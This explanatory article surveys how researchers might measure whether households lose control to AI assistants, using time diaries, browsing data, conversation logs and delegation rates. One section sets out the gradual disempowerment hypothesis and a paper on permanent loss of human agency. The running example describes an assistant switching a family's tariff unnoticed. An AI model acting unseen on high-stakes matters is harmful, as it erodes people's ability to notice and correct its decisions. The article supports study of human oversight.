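# Household indicators that people are losing control to AI assistance

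## What it would mean for a household to lose control

Household indicators of control measure, home by home, whether people who use AI assistance can still direct what it does for them. Interest in these indicators comes from a worry in AI safety research that people could hand planning, choosing and paperwork to AI systems in small, sensible steps and end up unable to exercise their right to decide, even though they formally kept that right throughout.

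In an invented household, two parents live with a ten-year-old and a disabled grandmother. An AI assistant orders the groceries, chooses the electricity tariff, pays the bills and completes the school's forms. It also drafted the grandmother's claim for a disability benefit. Every order and form goes out under a parent's name, and either parent could cancel the service tonight. The cupboards are full, nothing is overdue, and both parents have more free evenings than two years ago.

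Whether the family has gained or lost control of its affairs depends on other facts. One is whether either parent knows that the assistant switched their tariff in March. Another is whether a substituted brand of milk stays out of the next order after one of them rejects it. It also matters whether anyone in the house could find the school's portal and pay the rent on time if the service went down for a fortnight. Finally, if the benefits office, which runs its own automated system, cut the grandmother's award because of a wrong date in the claim, it would matter whether the family could find out why, reach an official with the authority to review the decision, and get the money restored.

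The answers also need to be compared with what the household could do before it had an assistant, because a household that has gained control and one that has lost it could look identical on any single day. If the parents had twice abandoned the benefit form before they had an assistant and then filed a claim with its help, they have gained control, even if neither could complete the form alone today. A family that used to run its own appeals and no longer knows the deadline has lost control.

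### Agency, control and what anyone can count

Agency is a person's ability to shape their own life by choosing and acting on their own values, though definitions vary. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025), a test of how far AI assistants support their users' agency, defines it as the capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment", and concedes that no definition will match everyone's intuition. It does not count a spasm in Parkinson's disease as an exercise of agency, because nothing the person cares about drives the movement. A grocery order that leaves a parent's account without reflecting anything the parent wants is a little like that spasm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), an analysis of conversations with the assistant Claude, is stricter and does not count people as empowered when they act effectively on values that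 manipulation or pressure has given them.

A person has meaningful control if they can notice a decision, change it, manage without the system and challenge the result. Formal control is only the right on paper to cancel, refuse or appeal. Meaningful control requires much less than constant supervision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how civilisation could fail, similarly allows that people in society at large can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component of their infrastructure. For example, few families understood the electricity grid even before AI.

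Nobody can observe agency directly, so researchers rely on indicators, which are repeatable measurements that serve as signs of something hidden, as a high temperature is a sign of infection. Aggregate statistics, such as average leisure time, employment or mean test scores, describe a whole population and can stay level while individual households move in opposite directions. What people say about their own control is also an indicator, but of perceived agency. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) caution in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that an immediate increase in perceived agency may not lead to material effects or long-term capacity.

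### Four abilities and the measures that test them

Splitting meaningful control into its four abilities makes it easier to test, because a household can lose any one of them and keep the rest.

| Ability | In the example household | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a decision | A parent knows the tariff changed, and spots the wrong date in the claim | Seeded-error test: researchers place known mistakes among an AI's outputs and count how many people catch |
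| Change it | The rejected milk stays out of later orders | Override rate: the share of the assistant's suggestions or actions that its user rejects, changes or reverses |
| Manage without the system | Someone can pay the bills and find the school's portal during an outage | Withdrawal test: people do the task without the AI they normally use, and researchers score the work |
| Challenge the result | The family gets the benefit decision explained, reviewed and corrected | Contestability: how often people who dispute an automated decision obtain an explanation, a review and a correction |

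The indicators match the four abilities less closely than a table suggests. A parent who reads every order and agrees with it will have an override rate of zero, but so will a parent who never looks, so the rate means little until a seeded-error test has shown whether anyone is reading. Success in challenging a result depends on the institution as much as on the family. Parents who know the rules perfectly can still write to an office that does not answer, and their failed appeal is then better evidence about the office than about their reliance on an assistant. Time diaries and counts of delegated decisions do not directly test any of the four abilities. They measure how much of a household's life is handled with AI, and so how much is at stake if the abilities weaken.

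The abilities may also depend on one another. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a causal chain for institutions run by very advanced AI: deeper delegation reduces human capacity, people without that capacity cannot contest the systems' decisions, and their loss of power becomes irreversible. If the same chain holds in households, scores on withdrawal tests should fall before success in appeals does. But parents who cannot draft an appeal may still win one through a welfare adviser or a different AI. The order could also be different, since a parent can stop noticing decisions long before forgetting how to make them.

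### Why delegation and lost skills are not yet lost control

Delegation means handing a task or decision to someone or something else, and households did plenty of it before computers. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, points to couples in which one partner remembers the birthdays and the other knows where the passports are. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people rely on outside supports to reduce their own mental work. People typically welcome the saved effort and added reliability, as Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe, but often also worry about what offloading does to their minds.

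Deference alone does not prove harm. Sharma and colleagues note that children rightly defer to their parents and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they cede authority. Their test is whether deference leads a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. By that test, severe cases were rare in the conversations they analysed.

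They treat deskilling, the loss of a skill or the failure to acquire it because a machine does the task, in the same way. In their example, a person who gains GPS and loses the ability to navigate by the stars has changed a habit but is no less empowered. They consider deskilling disempowering only when the lost skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters to oneself, or acting on it. In the example household, forgetting how to compare electricity tariffs is like forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Losing the ability to read a benefits letter and see that it misdescribes the grandmother's condition is far more serious, because the family can no longer tell what has happened to it. The same is true of a parent who has stopped forming any view of which school would suit the child.

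Star navigation is a doubtful example of a harmless loss. The US Naval Academy dropped it from the curriculum in 2006, then put three hours of it back into a required course in 2015. It did so because electronic navigation can fail through electrical faults, satellite malfunctions or cyberattack, as *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) explains.

Sharma and colleagues can accept all of this, because their definition covers outcomes in a given situation and deliberately excludes capacities. The outcome is fine while the satellites work, but the Navy was planning for the day they stop. The ability to manage without a system is held in reserve, so a definition based on outcomes won't detect its loss until the system fails, which is a good reason to test for it separately.

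Appiah argues that in many cases a reserve skill only has to exist somewhere in the system, so a few sailors with sextants may be enough to steady a fleet. By the same reasoning, one parent who can do the bills is enough, though the household loses that reserve if the parent is in hospital. Anyone designing a withdrawal test has to decide whether a free advice centre or a sister who is an accountant also counts as part of the household's reserve.

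*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy conference paper, separates harmful from harmless deskilling by the kind of skill lost. It accepts the use of a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator, but objects to relying on a language model to choose whom to date or to write one's first academic essay. It argues for protecting the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy: the capacity to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the capacities that democratic decision-making needs, and capacities such as moral cognition that it claims AI cannot simulate. That last criterion is unreliable because what AI can simulate keeps changing. Whether a skill is part of autonomy is a more stable test, and it works well for children. A before-and-after comparison would find no decline in a ten-year-old who never learns to weigh up a choice, because the child never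 had the skill.

A lower score on a withdrawal test is weak evidence that a household has lost control until we know which skill it has lost, what it needed that skill for, and whether anyone it can turn to for help still has it.

### Gradual disempowerment and the view that AI extends people

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over society through many ordinary steps of AI adoption, without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. People keep them that way partly through explicit acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative.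 In this account, both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human work. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when firms use economic power to shape regulation. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters.

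The milder version of this future is harder to detect. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Growth and apparent prosperity could hide the change, as full cupboards and paid bills do in the example household. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, which would be noticeable without subtle indicators.

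The hypothesis is about whole societies, and its connection to one family's groceries is indirect. Consumer spending is one of the main ways human preferences steer the economy, and Kulveit and colleagues cite a figure of around 70 percent for its share of US economic output. If assistants choose what to buy and nobody at home notices or corrects their choices, human preferences steer the economy less, even though the money still comes from households. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements mostly for large systems, such as AI's share of economic output or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and they leave open how to tell AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. The four abilities are one way to examine that distinction in a household.

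Household indicators cannot show that a loss of control is permanent, and permanence is what makes the hypothesis so grave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats loss and permanence separately. It uses *H* for the level of effective human agency at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and *Q* for the probability that people keep or regain meaningful agency once a hazardous process is under way. The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − *Q*. A household survey gives evidence about something like *H*, and a family that scores badly in a hard year can recover.

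The opposing view is that AI mostly extends what people can do. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems that mix the biological with the non-biological. On that view, a family using an assistant is doing what people have always done with notebooks and calendars. Some optimists add conditions. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) says collaborative tools multiply what people can do, provided the user supplies the expertise; a stethoscope doesn't help a layperson. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, reserves the word "augment" for cases where people keep meaningful control, have procedures for recovering from errors, and can go on learning. With these conditions, the extension view and the disempowerment hypothesis differ more on how often a loss of control will happen than on what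 would count as one.

A separate objection is that people push back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out collective action, conflict and reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems under threat. A parent might show reactance by turning off automatic ordering after one bad delivery. The objection has force, but it depends on people noticing what there is to resist. Evidence that households take decisions back after things go wrong would support Jedlička. If they keep delegating and the errors go unnoticed, the resistance he expects is missing from the households where it would have to start.

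### Why the household is the unit

Much of this activity does not appear in official statistics. Choosing a tariff or filling in a school form is unpaid, so it is not counted in employment or wage figures, and it happens in private, where no employer records it. The fashion and culture outlet nss magazine reports that OpenAI has acknowledged a shift in ChatGPT's use away from work and school and towards personal matters. That is a weak source for the trend, but the gap in the statistics does not depend on it.

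Individuals are a poor unit for a different reason, which is that members of a household depend on each other. A family may share one login, so a usage log can show one busy user when the home has three people, one of whom never uses the assistant but still lives with its choices. Decisions are shared too, since one grocery order feeds everyone and the parents' mistake on a benefit form can cost the grandmother money. Skills are spread across the home, so testing one parent alone could suggest that the family can't manage without the assistant when the other parent has paid the bills by hand for years.

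## Time diaries and browsing records

Official statistics cover unpaid work at home only through time diaries, in which people record a whole day, activity by activity. If AI assistants are taking over a household's planning and paperwork, the time its members spend on those tasks should change, and a diary might show it. Browsing records are a second source on the same hours and don't rely on anyone's memory.

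### How a 24-hour diary works

The main American time diary is the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics has run since 2003. An interviewer telephones one person aged 15 or over in each sampled household and goes through the previous day with them, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The interviewer records each activity, when and where it took place, and who was with them.

Coders then turn the person's own words into a six-digit code with three tiers, and the broad categories are more dependable than the fine ones. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone cleaning a kitchen, which it places under household activities (02), then housework (0201), then interior cleaning (020101). The official code list, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* (2025), instead puts "cleaning up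 the kitchen only" under kitchen and food clean-up (020203).

The published figure for an activity is a weighted average of minutes per day over everyone interviewed, including those who did none of it. Each person describes a single day. Unusual days cancel out in a national average, but one diary provides very little information about one household. In the example household, the interviewer might reach the parent who never pays the bills and ask about a Sunday.

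### Where assistants disappear in the codes

The code list puts making a shopping list on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, under household and personal organisation and planning (020902), the same code as making a list by hand. This is reasonable for a survey that sorts activities by purpose, but the code doesn't show who did the thinking. The time is recorded as planning whether a parent works out the week's meals and dictates twelve items to the device or accepts a list that the device has assembled from past orders. If accepting the list took thirty seconds where the job used to take ten minutes, the diary would show less planning, but not whether the parent now plans faster or has stopped planning.

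Seven other examples in the list mention Alexa or its speaker, the Amazon Echo:

- ordering groceries
- shopping for clothes
- comparing prices for a new vehicle
- hearing the news
- playing a podcast
- calling one's mother
- checking in for a flight

The list has an entry for checking MySpace but none for AI, chatbots or ChatGPT, so coders would have to classify a chatbot session by its purpose. Twenty minutes spent using a chatbot for the grandmother's claim might be coded as filling out forms to receive benefits, or as helping an adult in the household. If the parent told the interviewer only that they were "on the computer", the time could be coded as computer use for leisure, because that category includes unspecified computer use.

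A bigger gap is that time diaries miss what an assistant does alone, because it takes up nobody's time. When the assistant switched the family's tariff in March, no one in the house did anything, so even a perfect diary of that day would have no entry for it. A year earlier, a parent might have reported spending half an hour comparing tariffs. The only trace of the change is that this half hour is missing, and it would also be missing if the parent had not bothered to compare tariffs this year.

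European diaries can capture more than ATUS, whose interviewers generally record one activity at a time, with a few exceptions such as minding children. Under the guidelines for the Harmonised European Time Use Surveys, which the EU's statistical office Eurostat coordinates, people fill in their own diary in ten-minute slots, with one column for the main activity and another for anything they were doing at the same time. The second column matters because people often consult an assistant while doing something else. The British survey of 2014–15 also had a box to tick for any slot in which the person used a smartphone, tablet or computer, and it collected diaries from everyone in the household aged eight or over. Such diaries could show one parent dealing with a school form on a phone while cooking, and the other parent never dealing with a form at all. But the box records only that a device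 was used, so a parent who read a new tariff's terms and a parent who just tapped "accept" would both tick it.

### The AI questions planned for 2027

In a notice of 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed adding questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey. The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) reproduces the main passage. The answers would show whether people have used AI tools, for which tasks, how use differs between demographic and occupational groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure. Interviewers would ask the questions for two years, starting in January 2027. According to the notice, no federal survey currently links people's use of AI to a detailed record of their activities.

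The questions still needed clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal surveys. Comments closed on 8 September. The next step is usually a formal submission to that office, with another 30 days for comment. The core survey went through this step in the Department of Labor's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; American Time Use Survey*. No approval of the AI questions appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The core survey was approved on 29 September 2025, according to *Note to Reviewer* (Woods and Denton, 2025), but the Bureau is treating the AI questions as a new collection.

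If the AI questions go ahead, what researchers can learn from them will depend on how closely interviewers tie them to the diary. If interviewers ask about AI once, at the end of the interview, researchers could compare the days of users and non-users, but these groups also differ in age, income and much else. If they ask about each activity in turn, researchers could see, for example, that people who used AI for household paperwork spent twelve minutes on it while others spent thirty. The notice's promise of "activity-level detail" suggests something like the second approach, but the notice doesn't include the wording of the questions.

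Even that version would measure AI use but not control. None of the four listed aims covers who made the decision, whether the person checked the answer, or whether they could have managed without AI. People can report only the AI use they know about, so the tariff switch would be missing again. And because the ATUS interviews one person about one day, it can't compare the same family before and after getting an assistant. The diaries go back to 2003, but the link to AI would begin in 2027, when many households will already have been using these tools for years.

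### What happened to browsing time after ChatGPT

Browsing records can follow the same household over time. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used data from Comscore, a company that gives households free software and similar perks for installing a tracker on their home computers. The data cover over 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024 and include the web address, time and duration of each site visit. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the records include nearly two years before its release.

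The researchers had a language model label the 160,000 most visited sites as productive, leisure, mixed or advertising infrastructure. The productive category borrows from time-use research and includes education, job search, shopping and civic business. Two of the researchers labelled the top 70 sites by hand and adjusted the instructions until the model mostly agreed with their labels. The labels are crude because they apply to whole sites. All time on Google counts as productive, whether the search is for a tax deadline or a film star's age, and Google accounts for about a quarter of all productive time.

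A household counts as an adopter if its computer has visited ChatGPT even once. By the end of 2024, 16.3 percent had.

Simply comparing adopters with everyone else would be misleading. Someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without ChatGPT causing the extra time. Blank and colleagues therefore use an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but should affect later browsing in no other way. Their instrument is the share of a household's 2021 browsing time spent on sites, such as Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. They compare how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 among households of similar income and age in the same metropolitan area. These regressions use 42,886 households.

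The results are in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. A rise of *L* log points multiplies the original amount by *e* to the power *L*/100. The ranges in the last column follow from the published t-statistics.

| Time on home computers | Estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT, in log points | As a multiple | 95 percent range of the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | +124 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 |
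| Leisure sites | +151 | 4.5 | 1.1 to 18.5 |
| Productive sites, including ChatGPT | +1 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Mixed sites | −29 | 0.75 | 0.2 to 2.6 |

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a household that spent 20 minutes a week on leisure sites went to about 90 minutes after adopting ChatGPT. The central estimate for time on productive sites is no change, but the range is wide enough to include a fall of more than half or a more than doubling. The estimates for shares of browsing time are more precise: leisure gained about 31 percentage points and productive sites lost about 21.

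The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size of 4.5. Households one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4 percent more. The method attributes the whole 4 percent to the extra 2.5 percent of households who adopted, so the estimated effect on each of those households is very large. Any other link between 2021 browsing and later leisure, even a slight one, would be magnified in the same way. Schooling is a likely one, since many of the high-scoring sites are for homework, and a teenager who used Quizlet every night in 2021 may have had more time for games by 2024 with or without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues partly address this problem. They control for the broad categories of site each household visited, and they find no significant difference in trends during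 the year before the release.

The data also don't show that the extra leisure time came from chores. Productive browsing stayed level in the central estimate while total browsing more than tripled, so the additional hours came from time away from the home computer, possibly from television, sleep or a phone. The tracker doesn't cover mobile devices or offline activity, so a family that moved its games from a tablet to a laptop would appear to have gained leisure. Blank and colleagues warn against extending the results to everything people do at home.

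### From minutes to an efficiency gain

The claim that ChatGPT frees up time depends on a model. Blank and colleagues can see how long people spend on a task but not what they get done, so they estimate how much productive browsing to expect and treat any shortfall in the actual amount as efficiency.

Rain keeps people indoors for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so the study uses it to measure how households normally divide extra time online. When total browsing rises by 1 percent, productive browsing rises by 0.93 percent and leisure browsing by 1.37 percent, a ratio of 0.68. At that ratio, a rise of 151 log points in leisure browsing should have come with a rise of about 102 in productive browsing, but the actual rise was 1. In the model, the missing 101 log points come from ChatGPT making productive tasks more efficient, a gain of around 175 percent (*e*^1.01 ≈ 2.75).

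That is the top of their preferred range, 76 to 176 percent. The bottom comes from assuming that ChatGPT also makes leisure more efficient, by half as much as it does productive tasks. Other assumptions in the same table bring the gain down to about 1 percent.

Even the preferred range is easy to misread, because it is what Iscenko and colleagues call a scaled gain. It equals (1 − *η*) × ln(1 + *δ*), where *δ* is the actual gain in efficiency and *η* reflects how quickly extra productive output loses its value to the household. With their preferred *η* of about 0.84, undoing the scaling implies that productive tasks became roughly 30 to 500 times as efficient, which is not believable for a category that runs from homework to shopping. They also convert the range into time savings of 43 to 64 percent, but that conversion treats the scaled gain as an ordinary one. The evidence supports a shift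 in the mix of browsing towards leisure, but not a particular number of hours saved.

To infer what people used ChatGPT for, Blank and colleagues looked at the other sites a household visited in the same half hour. Productive sites took up 80 percent of that browsing, 25 percentage points more than among similar households that never used ChatGPT. Many of the thirty sites most over-represented in those half hours are for coursework, and others are for job hunting or writing. None is a benefits office, electricity supplier or tax service. That may be because a task completed entirely inside ChatGPT leaves no trace on other sites, as they acknowledge. Still, the productive time in this study involved much more homework than the kind of paperwork that could cost the grandmother her award.

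### Google's map of AI conversations

Conversation logs show some of what browsing records miss. For ATLAS, a project on how people use Google's AI products, Iscenko and colleagues took about 15 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. Software removed identifying details, summarised each conversation and grouped similar ones, and a language model matched each group to an ATUS activity. The analysis of home life uses about 10 million conversations from the Gemini app and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google search. More than 86 percent of these conversations were unrelated to paid work.

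The researchers use activity codes from the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) to compare what Americans ask AI about with how they spend their time. For each activity, they divide its share of non-work conversations by its share of waking, non-work time. An activity that filled 0.2 percent of the time and 4 percent of the conversations would score 20. Government services and civic obligations score almost 20, the highest of any broad category. Professional and personal care services, which include legal, financial and medical matters, score over 7, and education scores 5.8. Eating and drinking has a share of time about 18 times its share of conversations. Within the government category, the largest group of conversations is about obtaining licences and paying taxes, fines or fees, followed by civic duties such as voting and jury service, and then social services.

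ATLAS finds that people are turning to AI disproportionately when they deal with institutions that make decisions about them and an error can lose them money or legal standing. This is the paper's most useful finding for anyone worried about households losing control, and a monitoring effort with a limited budget could reasonably start with these dealings.

The ratio would make a poor indicator, though. It compares a count of conversations with a number of minutes, and part of the gap exists because tax rules raise more questions than lunch does. It can also rise either because people ask AI more about benefits while spending as long on their claims as before, or because they ask as much as before but spend less time on their claims.

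Iscenko and colleagues also report that around half of the medical, legal, financial and government conversations happen outside nine-to-five office hours, which they take as a sign that AI helps people get past closed offices. That may be true for some people, but these conversations lean towards office hours. Weekday office hours make up only a little over a third of waking time, so if questions came evenly through the waking week, nearly two thirds would fall outside them.

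The matching also has problems. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared chat-log measures with a national survey of workers and found that the chat-log measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities. They studied paid work, but a household chat about "a form" could easily be classified too generically as well. Iscenko and colleagues are more confident in their broad categories than in their detailed ones.

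ATLAS can't show whether the help worked or saved time. The report's headline estimate values household time savings at around $100 billion a year in the US, but it assumes a saving of 30 minutes a week. None of that value would appear in standard output figures. No one can use ATLAS to follow a household either, because the privacy measures break the link between conversations and people.

Iscenko and colleagues sorted work conversations by intent, distinguishing requests for the AI to do a whole task from requests for a draft, a review, ideas or information. People sought full automation in fewer than 10 percent of conversations about non-routine thinking tasks, compared with more than a quarter for routine ones. The researchers report no such split for household conversations, where it would be very informative if Google applied the same method. At the moment, asking how to appeal a benefits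 decision and asking the AI to write and send the appeal are both classified as conversations about government services, although they are very different requests.

### More choice, or withdrawal from one's own affairs

Blank and colleagues see the extra leisure as a gain in welfare, because the household gets its tasks done with less effort and uses the time saved as it likes. There is a good case for this view. Few people value the hour they spend comparing electricity tariffs, and a parent who spends it playing a game with a ten-year-old instead arguably has more agency than before. Time spent on productive browsing also stayed flat, which gives the view some support, since we would expect it to fall if families were abandoning their affairs to an assistant.

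The other reading is that people are withdrawing, and that leisure has replaced comparing and reading for themselves. The same data offer some support for this. Among adopters, the share of browsing that went to search sites fell by about 18 percentage points and the share for news by about 4, while games gained about 10. Blank and colleagues give the example of someone with a leaking tap who used to spend 20 to 30 minutes on forums and videos and can now get instructions from ChatGPT in under two minutes. The time saved is nearly all gain for a tap, but someone checking the grandmother's claim might have noticed the wrong date during those 20 minutes of reading several sources.

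Total productive time can't distinguish the two cases, because it can stay the same while the activities change. A family might spend three more hours a week on homework and three fewer on bills and letters. The amount of work completed can't distinguish them either, since the forms go out on time in both cases.

It would help to compare the time households spend on low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. A household that is using AI to gain choice would likely spend less time choosing groceries and tariffs, but as much or more time choosing a school or reading a letter about the grandmother's award. A household that is withdrawing would likely spend less time on all of these. The planned ATUS questions could give a rough national picture if interviewers link AI use to each activity, but few people deal with a government office on any given day, so the sample of important cases would be small.

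A better study would follow the same families for a year or more, starting before they adopt an assistant, with diaries from every member and records from phones as well as computers. The assistant's log would show decisions that no one in the family spent time on. Each month, researchers could pick a few entries from the log and ask the adults what had been decided and why. A parent who spends four minutes a week on bills but knows about the March tariff switch has delegated a chore, whereas free evenings are more likely to be a sign of lost control if neither parent has heard of the switch.

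## How many decisions are handed to AI

The delegation rate is the share of decisions of a given kind that a household hands to an AI system. Researchers can count these decisions even when they would leave no entry in a time diary, as with the tariff switch in March, a decision that a parent used to make.

### Five levels of involvement

A parent can use an assistant to help choose a tariff and still make the decision themselves. Surveys often combine five levels of AI involvement that are worth separating.

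| Level | What the assistant does about the tariff | What the parent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Explains what a standing charge is | Everything |
| Asking its advice | Recommends a tariff when asked | Whether to follow the advice or look elsewhere |
| Letting it narrow the options | Shows three of the sixty tariffs on sale | Which of the three to take |
| Letting it act after approval | Prepares the switch and waits for a tap on "accept" | Yes or no |
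| Letting it act alone | Makes the switch and files the confirmation | Nothing, unless the parent notices and reverses it |

The assistant does more at each higher level, but the parent doesn't always have less control. A parent who asks for advice and always follows it may leave more of the deciding to the assistant than one who reads each contract before tapping "accept".

A decision is clearly delegated when the assistant acts alone. Actions that a parent approves are harder to classify because the parent may not have checked them, so researchers should report them separately. Counts of delegated decisions usually leave out cases where the assistant offers a shortlist, because a person makes the final choice.

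### Computing the rate

The delegation rate for one kind of decision is *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of decisions the household delegated in a given period and *n* is the number it faced. If the assistant chose 70 of the 75 items in a month's groceries without asking, the rate for groceries is 93 percent.

An overall rate is less informative because most household decisions are trivial. One remedy is to give each decision *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for its stakes, and to set *x*ᵢ to 1 if the household delegated it and 0 if it did not. The weighted rate is Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, the delegated stakes divided by all the stakes. Here is an invented month in the example household, counting only decisions that the assistant made alone:

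| Kind of decision | Number | Delegated | Weight of each | Total stakes | Delegated stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery items | 75 | 70 | 1 | 75 | 70 |
| Bills and subscriptions | 15 | 8 | 4 | 60 | 32 |
| School forms and appointments | 6 | 2 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| The grandmother's care and benefits, and the choice of school | 4 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | | 595 | 122 |

The family has delegated 80 percent of its decisions (the plain rate), but those decisions carry only about 21 percent of the total stakes (the weighted rate). If the parents also let the assistant renew the grandmother's benefit claim by itself, the plain rate would rise to 81 percent and the weighted rate to 37 percent. If they handed over the last five grocery items instead, the plain rate would rise to 85 percent and the weighted rate would barely change.

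The weighted rate depends heavily on the weights, and no set of weights is the correct one. The same family would have delegated 44 percent of the stakes if the most important decisions had a weight of 20 instead of 100. Researchers could base the weights on the money involved, on how hard a mistake is to undo, or on the family's own ratings. They should fix the weights before collecting data and show the result under several sets. Some stakes also become clear only afterwards. For example, entering a date on a form may look trivial, but the benefits office may later cut an award because of that date.

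Counting the decisions is difficult too. A weekly order could count as one decision or forty. An assistant may also make decisions that nobody made before. If it reviewed the tariff every day, it would add 30 delegated decisions a month and raise the family's plain rate from 80 to about 85 percent, even though the family would still make every decision it made before. Counting only a fixed list of matters that the household had to settle before it got an assistant, such as which electricity supplier to use this year, would avoid this. Standing instructions need their own category, because a parent who tells the assistant never to buy a certain brand has made a decision that the assistant carries out many times.

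### What surveys of AI use record

Large surveys mostly cover the first two levels, using AI and asking its advice. The US Census Bureau asked households about AI in June 2025 and released the results in April 2026. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, 57 percent of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. The most common use was finding information, at 35 percent.

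Only 4.5 percent said they had used AI instead of hiring a person. That question comes closest to measuring whether work has moved to AI, but it would miss a family that used to do its own paperwork and now leaves it to an AI assistant. Household use rose with income, from 40 percent below $25,000 a year to 77 percent at $150,000 or more. The national average is therefore a weak guide to AI use among lower-income families, who are more likely to depend on a benefits office.

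Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 49 percent use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024 (though the question wording changed), and that 24 percent use them daily. Pew asked about purposes such as searching for information (42 percent) and getting medical advice (20 percent), but its list doesn't distinguish between getting an answer and letting the AI act on it.

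Later Pew reports show how much the kind of decision matters. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the share who do so at 8 percent of adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found people using chatbots both to learn more about lab results and to diagnose themselves. Someone who has a lab result explained before seeing a doctor and someone who accepts a chatbot's diagnosis and cancels the appointment both count as health users, but only the second has let AI settle a serious question.

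Answers about frequency are even harder to interpret. Pew Research Center (2026) asked, "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" The share answering "several times a day" or more fell from 28 percent in December 2022 to 22 percent in February 2024, then rose to 36 percent in February 2026. ChatGPT was gaining users throughout, so the early decline probably reflects a change in what people thought of as AI.

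People often don't know that they have used AI. In the Pew survey, 10 percent were unsure whether they ever read the AI summaries above search results. A group of statisticians convened by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, concluded that general AI use is difficult to measure by asking people directly. Their *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) recommends that surveys ask only about conscious use, and about specific activities or areas of life instead of "AI" in general.

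Surveying people about the AI use they are aware of is a good way to measure adoption, but a delegation rate based on those answers would leave out decisions that nobody at home noticed, such as a tariff switch. To find those, researchers would have to combine the survey with the assistant's log or the supplier's records.

### What people say they would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey ran between April and July 2026. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from booking travel to support in emotional distress, and showed each person one scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

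Of the 2,601 answers, 15 percent were "the entire amount" and 16 percent were "none". People most often wanted to hand over the whole task in communication (25 percent of answers) and travel (21 percent). For mental health and emotional support, 10 percent of answers were "the entire amount" and 32 percent were "none". Answers on personal finance were divided, with the third-highest share for "the entire amount" and the second-highest for "none".

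Once the researchers had adjusted for trust in the AI and other factors, people who thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of people they cared about, were no less willing to automate it. Trust had by far the strongest association with automation. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more on the five-point automation scale. Higher stakes may still reduce automation indirectly, by lowering trust. Trust in an assistant could lead a family to hand over important decisions as well as trivial ones.

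The scale measures how much work people would hand over, but not how much authority. Someone who wants the AI to arrange a whole appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming" could choose "the entire amount", and so could someone who never wants to hear about it. Wheeler and colleagues conclude from the written answers that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human stays involved. That may be right, but only 9 percent of the written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Many people may have taken that right for granted, since the question asked how they would like the AI to do the task.

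The sample also leans towards enthusiasts. About 62 percent had a positive view of AI, and 88 percent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

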